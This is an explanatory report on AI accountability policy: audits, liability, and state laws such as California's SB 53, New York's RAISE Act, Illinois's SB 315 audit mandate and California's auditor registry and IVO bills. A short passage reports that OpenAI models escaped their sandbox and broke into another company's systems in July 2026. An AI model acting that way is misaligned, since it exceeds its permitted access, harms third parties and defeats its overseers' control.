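# Holding AI companies accountable: independent audits, liability for harm, and a say for workers and citizens

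## What is being proposed and why

AI accountability is the effort to make the companies that build and use artificial intelligence answer for what their systems do. Lawmakers, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed three main ways to do this. Audits would let outsiders check a company before or after it puts a system into use. Liability rules would make the company pay after the system has caused harm. Participation rights would let workers and citizens influence how the system is used and whether it is used at all.

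Each kind of proposal addresses a different problem. AI companies largely test their own models and report their own results. Someone harmed by an AI system may struggle to show which company was at fault. And the people who work with a system, or live with its decisions, often have no say in choosing it.

### A hospital, a vendor and a developer

Suppose a hospital buys software that summarizes patients' records for its doctors. The vendor pays a larger company for access to the language model the software uses. The software leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient nearly dies.

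The company that trained the model is the developer. A deployer is a company or agency that puts a model to use in a product, service or decision, so the vendor and the hospital are both deployers here. (One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models through ChatGPT.)

Any of them could have caused the omission. The model may tend to drop details from long documents, which the developer could have discovered by testing. The vendor may have shortened the record to save on computing costs. It could also have checked every summary against the patient's allergy list. The hospital may have switched the product on without a trial, or left its doctors too little time to open the full record. The patient could not have prevented any of this but bears the injury. If the patient sues, the hospital is the obvious defendant, while the developer is two contracts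 away and may never learn of the case.

Real chains are longer, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven stages: chip designers, cloud providers, data suppliers, developers, deployers, supporting platforms and end users. The paper advises lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. One of its design factors is the "least-cost avoider," legal theory's term for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. In the hospital case that is probably the vendor, since an allergy check is cheap to build. But if the model drops details in every product that relies on it, one fix by the developer would cost less than a separate fix by each vendor. However, rules that apply further up the chain are blunter. A duty on the developer affects every use of the model, including uses where a missing detail hurts nobody.

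### What each proposal would do

In an audit, someone outside the company checks whether its claims are true and whether it meets a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see. An evaluation only tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance by giving it a thousand patient records and counting the allergies it misses. An auditor might repeat that evaluation, but would also ask whether the developer ran the tests it described, whether it tested the version it sold, and what its managers did about a bad result.

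The main argument for outside assessors is that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders can bring expertise and perspectives that an internal team lacks. It also points to a serious weakness, which independence does not fix: evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain very hard to build.

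Liability works through the courts, and the legal standard determines what the injured patient has to prove. Under negligence, a company is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the patient needs evidence of how the vendor or the hospital behaved, much of which is in the companies' own files. Under strict liability, the patient has to show that the system caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Product liability makes the maker or seller pay for harm from a defective product, so the dispute is about the condition of the software rather than the company's conduct. It often requires no proof of carelessness, and so overlaps with strict liability. All three can also change companies' behavior in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

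Participation rights give workers and citizens a say in choices that audits and lawsuits don't settle, such as whether the hospital should use the software at all and how many minutes a doctor should have for each record. One form is codetermination, which gives workers' representatives a legal right to agree to or block certain decisions by the employer. Another is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Doctors and nurses would probably notice a bad schedule sooner than an auditor would, but they are much less likely to spot a flaw in the model's training.

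### The NTIA report of 2024

In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set out audits and liability as parts of one system. It had asked the public 34 questions about AI accountability a year earlier and received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. Of the roughly 175 from organizations, 48% came from industry and 37% from nonprofit advocacy groups.

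The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain. Companies disclose information and give access to their systems; independent evaluators and auditors use that material; and regulators, courts and customers act on the findings. If any link is missing, the others lose much of their value. Goodman writes, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." In the hospital case, a published test result helps the patient only if someone has checked it and a court or regulator can act on it.

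NTIA made eight recommendations, which were firmer on audits than on liability. It said federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed," using existing or new powers. For liability, it said agencies should work out with interested parties how existing rules apply to AI, and supplement those rules where necessary. The agency's fact sheet, NTIA (2024), left out "as needed" and said agencies should require audits of high-risk systems. Goodman also wanted workers and affected communities to have the power to expose problems and hold companies to account, but none of the eight recommendations gave them the right to make any decisions.

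Alan Davidson, who then led NTIA, compared the plan to the financial audits of public companies. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, he expected a working system to take years, partly because the country would need a workforce of AI auditors. The policy analyst Hodan Omaar criticized the plan in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). She argued that American businesses should be hiring AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster as the technology changes.

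Congress has not enacted the audit duties or the liability standards, but states have passed many AI laws. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision systems. Two of those laws deal with the developers of the most powerful models.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

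California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report instead. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), the leaders of the expert group welcomed the new law as a step toward their principle of "trust but verify."

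*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, protects the model from theft and handles incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

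New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, repeats most of this language. It differs mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
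| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | None |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

New York's new office may prove more important than the larger fines. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that the office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. The developers will pay its running costs.

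Neither law would help the hospital patient much. Both concern "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly creates no private right to sue, and it allows a developer to argue that someone else in the chain was responsible. Both laws leave existing liability rules in place, so victims must rely on those.

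### Why a published framework is not proof

Both laws make it a violation for a company to break its own framework, but violations are hard to detect because the developer writes the framework, carries out the assessments and summarizes the results. It may also redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports and internal-use assessments go to state officials, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. SB 53 does not provide for an outsider to inspect the company and check whether it follows its framework.

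A dispute arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires for such models. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it.

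The Midas Project built its case by comparing the framework with the company's safety report, both of which were public. Outsiders could not examine the evidence behind the judgment on autonomy. An auditor with access to that evidence could have, but access alone would not have settled what the ambiguous sentence meant. Settling that requires somebody other than the company to have the authority to interpret the standard. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

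Incident reporting has a similar gap. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 episode in which its models broke into another company's systems. California now alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

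OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it with mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, the head of a smaller AI company, warned that the cost of such rules could shield established firms from newer competitors, but accepted that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The $500 million threshold spares small companies from the heaviest duties for now, so his objection would be strongest if lawmakers later lowered it.

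According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, California legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The federal government has meanwhile pushed for lighter rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House wants Congress to override those laws (pre-emption). Another order, in June 2026, invited developers to give the government early access to their models voluntarily. Illinois, by contrast, made outside audits compulsory.

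## Illinois's annual audits of large AI developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, widely known by its bill number, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws in requiring published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. It adds a yearly outside audit, which no US state had required of AI developers before. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

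### Which companies and which risks

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The computing total includes any further training the developer does on an existing model. A company that passes only the computing threshold does not need an auditor, but it must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

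The Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines most of what an auditor will look at. As in California and New York, it covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, and that involve weapons, unsupervised crime or a loss of control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material," and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "expert-level assistance," and unsupervised conduct only if it is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

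Lawmakers excluded information that people could find in similar form without an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

This definition is narrow. Suppose a thousand hospitals used the record-summarizing software described earlier, and 200 patients died in a year because it left out their allergies. The model would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or escaped control, and the deaths would probably also count as separate incidents. The developer's framework would not have to cover such errors, and the auditor would have no reason to look for them.

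### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. From then on, a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit." A company that crosses the thresholds after that date has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

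The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have "a financial interest in the other party," and the fee may not depend on the result. These financial rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically.

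The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including complete versions of any documents it published with redactions. The developer may impose security rules, such as forbidding the auditor to copy or remove documents, restricting note-taking, and requiring that all reading take place on its premises. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model itself and, unlike some audit designs, does not define levels of access.

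The auditor then writes a report, which must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any "material deviations," with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power;
- who took part in the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

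The lead auditor has to sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may withhold passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so only the developer and the auditor are certain to see the full text. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

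The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have let officials see more than the one that became law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, filed that version on May 11 and replaced it on May 19 with a rewritten amendment, which contained the final audit clause.

| | Version of May 11 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Audits start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
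| Standard for the audit | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence and no financial interest |
| Developer's power to restrict notes and copies | None stated | Yes |
| Faults the report must describe | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | "Material deviations" |
| Redactions in the copy officials can request | Only those that federal law requires | Also trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |

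The new version made it harder to hire an unqualified auditor but let developers withhold more from the state. According to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers made the changes in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

### What a clean report would leave open

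The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section," meaning Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to write a framework and comply with it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and avoid misleading statements about them. The auditor is therefore largely checking whether the company kept its own promises.

A company might promise in its framework to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and then to have a vice president approve the release. An auditor can check when the test was run, whether it used the released version, and whether the vice president saw the result before approving the release. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was hard enough or whether the company set its danger threshold too high.

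Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this limit. In Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, he points out that a company could promise four steps, carry out all four, and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to evaluate a model's risks and judge when it is ready for release.

The Illinois General Assembly listed ten topics that a framework must address, from danger thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer also violates the law if it breaks its own framework. Together, these rules give developers an incentive to make vague promises. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, quotes one from an existing framework: "we may also solicit external expert input." A company cannot break a promise that it "may"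 do something. It can also replace a precise promise with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The required audit does not cover the Act's sections on incident reports and whistleblower protections. The auditor would examine the company's procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but would not have to confirm that every report reached the state within the 72-hour limit.

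Even so, the Act would give an auditor the access that the Midas Project lacked in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor could also give an opinion on an ambiguous sentence in a framework, but only a court could issue a binding interpretation.

### Fines and other pressures

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the framework. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, but the conduct it describes may be.

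These sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it would take in the $1 million for a first violation in about eight minutes and the $3 million for a later one in about 23. Ten violations would cost at most $28 million, or a little over three and a half hours of revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours' worth.

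If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. The Act also does not let the state block a model after a bad audit report.

Publicity may deter companies more. A signed finding of material deviations would give journalists, customers and investors something more reliable than an advocacy group's accusation. Its effect would depend on how much the developer could redact. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can tell the attorney general about violations, and the Illinois General Assembly prohibited retaliation against them. The Act gives victims no new right to sue but does not change their existing rights, so an injured person's lawyer might use a published finding as evidence of carelessness. Nobody can measure these effects yet because the audits have not started.

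### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that Illinois would not have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they had complied. She called the law "reverse federalism," meaning that states adopt shared rules one by one and build momentum for federal rules. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models become more powerful.

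OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill that would have let AI companies avoid liability for catastrophic harm, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield.

The companies also had practical reasons to accept SB 315. They already had to publish frameworks in California, and matching state laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, so Dougherty says the three laws amount to a national standard.

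Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, argued that startups would have to spend scarce money on lawyers. He also complained that the audit requirement broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The cost argument is weak for now, since a startup with few or no lawyers is unlikely to reach the threshold of $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million is "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and the threshold may come to include many more companies.

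The audit clause could still change before 2028. Industry lobbyists plan to ask for adjustments, as Miller (2026) reports in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the audit requirement may make the Act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September 2026, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the industry while preserving the states' ability to oversee it (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

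### The shortage of qualified auditors

The main objection to the law is that hardly anyone is qualified to do the audits. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from accounting, where it refers to the established rules for auditing financial statements. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that nothing comparable exists for the safety of frontier models. No organization certifies the auditors, and there is no agreed method for them to follow. In NetChoice's view, companies would face fines for failing to do something impossible. (The group also attacked a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk," which is not in the final Act.)

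John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the first version of the bill would have stopped his next-door neighbor from serving as the auditor. He became a co-sponsor after the amendments.

Another trade group, CCIA, wanted Illinois to study the problem first. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) recommends Virginia's approach. Virginia has told a state department to examine whether it could license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private or nonprofit bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. The department must also find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist.

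In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) compare two kinds of organization that could plausibly do the audits. Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against written rules, but they would have to add expertise in frontier models to their methods. Specialized AI evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The two writers co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a stake in this market.

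They believe the Act rules out auditors with such relationships. The wording is less clear, because the Act bans a "financial interest" without defining it and expressly allows developers to pay auditors for their services. If a court read the ban strictly, some of the most knowledgeable candidates would be ineligible.

Supporters answer that the law will create the profession of AI auditors it needs. NYU Stern points out that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, almost 18 months from the signing, and expects the mandate to speed up work on standards and methods. Trial runs could also help, and lawyers at the firm Skadden suggest that developers consider one before the duty begins (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). NYU Stern also argues that the required audit is modest because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without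 settling how to measure a model's dangers.

Malackowski and Malackowski also cite historical precedents. In 1894, when electrical fires were common and manufacturers vouched for their own products, an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 later built up financial auditing. These examples only partly support the Illinois law. The writers themselves say that a profession forms around an existing way of measuring, and that the securities laws came with independence rules and documented methods. Illinois has set a few independence rules but left the methods to others.

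The objection applies more to some parts of the audit than to others. A competent accounting firm could check whether a developer published its framework on time, ran the tests it listed and gave a named executive the power to delay a release. The firm would need specialists to judge whether the test results supported the developer's conclusion that a model was safe to release, and there are no accepted rules for this. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same developer had "substantially complied," and the Act has no procedure for resolving such disagreements. NYU Stern suggests that the emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

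An auditor can easily meet loose standards, so NetChoice is probably wrong that companies will find compliance impossible. The greater danger is a superficial audit that finds nothing. CCIA came closer to identifying this problem when it warned of "process for process's sake." The Act creates no auditor license that could be revoked for careless work, and its fines for skipping audits or violating frameworks apply only to developers. California has addressed auditor registration separately.

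## California's rules on who may audit AI

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors rather than AI companies. AB 1405 creates a public registry and requires anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to join it. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Auditors may apply for this designation but do not need it.

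SB 813 expressly leaves companies free to develop and use AI without an audit, so no AI company has to hire a registered auditor or IVO. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements," but the new duties fall on the auditors and on the Government Operations Agency, the part of the state government that includes its technology department.

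### The registry of auditors

California lawmakers had proposed mandatory AI audits several times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots that once required audits, and notes that California had not enacted any bill that still included such a requirement. It finds a likely reason in a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent," with no standard procedures and too few resources. They also complained that nobody governed the auditors' professional conduct. Unlike accountants, AI auditors had no license that they could lose for a careless audit.

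AB 1405 deals with part of that complaint. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer hires a firm to check whether its staff follow the safety framework that SB 53 requires, the firm must register. A laboratory hired only to measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon probably does not have to, because it is testing the model and not the company's controls.

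To register, an auditor pays a fee and lists the California laws under which it works, along with any certifications it holds. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information. The law requires no exam and gives the agency no express power to reject an applicant, so someone without auditing expertise could probably register. That person would break the law only by taking on an audit without the necessary knowledge and skills.

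California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment, though it may accept reasonable pay. It also may not audit a system or process it helped design, or assign anyone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

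The rule against auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker. The 2025 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward has a reason to be lenient.

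The auditor gives the company a report that must describe any deficiencies and possible remedies, and disclose any important evidence or access the auditor lacked. That disclosure is valuable because a clean result means little if the company withheld much of the evidence. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

### Disciplining auditors

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. It can remove a registered auditor who breaks the rules, but must first give notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not punish employees who report them. The technology trade group TechNet and its allies said this whistleblower protection duplicated existing law, but legislators kept it.

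AB 1405 sets no fines, and its removal clause applies only to auditors who have registered. Someone who sells covered audits without registering breaks the law, but the state would have to rely on other laws to penalize them. The trade groups had also wanted the law to require auditors to protect trade secrets. The 2025 version did, but the final law does not, so companies will have to put confidentiality terms in their contracts.

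If licensed accountants comply with their profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports. The California Board of Accountancy, which can already discipline them, investigates complaints. This arrangement meets the trade groups' demand for professional discipline better for accounting firms than for specialized AI laboratories, which have no comparable board.

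Cost may be a problem too. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered that cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would exclude small laboratories. The law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of the program but does not require them to cover all of it, so the state could subsidize the registry while the field is small.

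Supporters expected the number of auditors to grow. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, argued that people move into new markets, and that a public list would help businesses that have never hired an auditor. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, thought the field too immature for mandatory private-sector audits and preferred impact assessments. Registration will make auditors easier to find and remove, but it won't create new customers for them, as Illinois's audit requirement will. That requirement starts a year before California has to open its registry.

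### Designation as an IVO

SB 813 sets stricter requirements for those who want the IVO title. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to submit and how it will judge them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measurements, employs people with enough technical skill, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

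The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that account for failings such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it does not have to report its findings about any AI model.

An IVO could judge whether a developer's tests were hard enough and how dangerous the model is, which Illinois's audit does not do. However, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and SB 813 does not require IVOs to agree on them. Two IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, each using methods described in its successful application.

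Companies also need a reason to hire an IVO. The first AI version of SB 813 gave them a very strong one.

### The offer of legal protection

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March, its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the entire text with a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," later called IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. McNerney's office announced that the standards would be voluntary and that developers who met them would receive "certain legal protections," an arrangement known as a safe harbor.

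Lawmakers then changed both the protection and the body in charge.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a full defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
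| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a seven-member commission's criteria | An audit that follows a published standard is relevant but not conclusive |
| Final law | Government Operations Agency | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the March version, if the vendor had obtained a certificate for its record-summarizing software, the hospital patient described earlier would have lost against both the vendor and the hospital. The patient would have lost even after proving that the vendor carelessly shortened the records and that the hospital ignored complaints from its own doctors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defense would have protected developers, deployers and users. It covered all claims for injury and property damage, apparently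 including product liability claims that need no proof of carelessness.

The May version was much milder. It protected only developers, including companies that build applications, so it would have covered the vendor but not the hospital. The patient could also have overcome the presumption with evidence of carelessness. Anyone suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway, so the presumption gave developers less protection than it might seem, although a certificate would probably still have impressed a jury. The presumption would also have had little effect on claims that do not depend on carelessness.

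### Why the trade might attract companies

An outside audit costs money, exposes confidential information and may produce a written record of problems, so few companies will volunteer for one without getting something in return. Legal protection is an attractive incentive because it costs the state little money, while a single large verdict could cost a company more than many years of audits.

Supporters also wanted to avoid fixed rules. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could update their standards more quickly. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary design, arguing that it would make risks manageable without heavy-handed regulation, but advised lawmakers to be careful about who would certify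 that a company was making a good-faith effort.

In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, compared the private assessors to existing standard-setters such as the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, and LEED, which certifies environmentally friendly buildings. These precedents support the idea that private experts can write useful standards, but not the legal shield, since a LEED certificate does not protect a builder from a lawsuit if a balcony collapses.

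### Victims and lenient certifiers

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March version of the bill, the pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. The only penalty was that the certifier might lose its designation. A deployer would also have had a reason not to investigate known dangers, since knowing less about them would make it harder to prove that the deployer had acted intentionally.

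According to the analysis, there was also a risk of a race to the bottom among certifiers. They would be competing for clients who wanted legal protection, so the certifier with the easiest test could attract the most business. The attorney general could revoke a designation if a certified system caused "a significant harm," which gave certifiers some reason to be careful. But that harm might come years after the certifier had been paid, if it came at all.

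State supervision would have been weak. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one organization and could not have modified an applicant's plan, and each organization would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organizations were qualified. The bill would have given Fathom a valuable position in a very small market, though that does not make its arguments wrong.

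The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that a good certificate would be useful even without immunity, because courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A company could argue that meeting a certifier's demanding standards amounted to reasonable care, but if the standards were weak, the victim could show that. This objection is strong because, without immunity, companies would still get much of the reward for a rigorous audit, while a lenient one would be worth less to them.

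### What the final law does about liability

As enacted, SB 813 comes close to the plaintiffs' lawyers' position. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to meet such a standard does not, on its own, make a company liable.

In the hospital case, the vendor could show the jury a favorable audit, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the auditor never tested long records. An unfavorable audit would help the patient, especially if the auditor had warned the vendor about missing allergies and the vendor had done nothing. Under AB 1405, auditors must describe the deficiencies they find in a covered audit and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

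Some companies may therefore decide that they are safer without an audit. TechNet complained in January 2026 that the bill "lacks clear incentives," and that criticism still applies to the final law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. Nobody can test that yet, because the state has not designated any IVOs.

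### A standing board for audit standards

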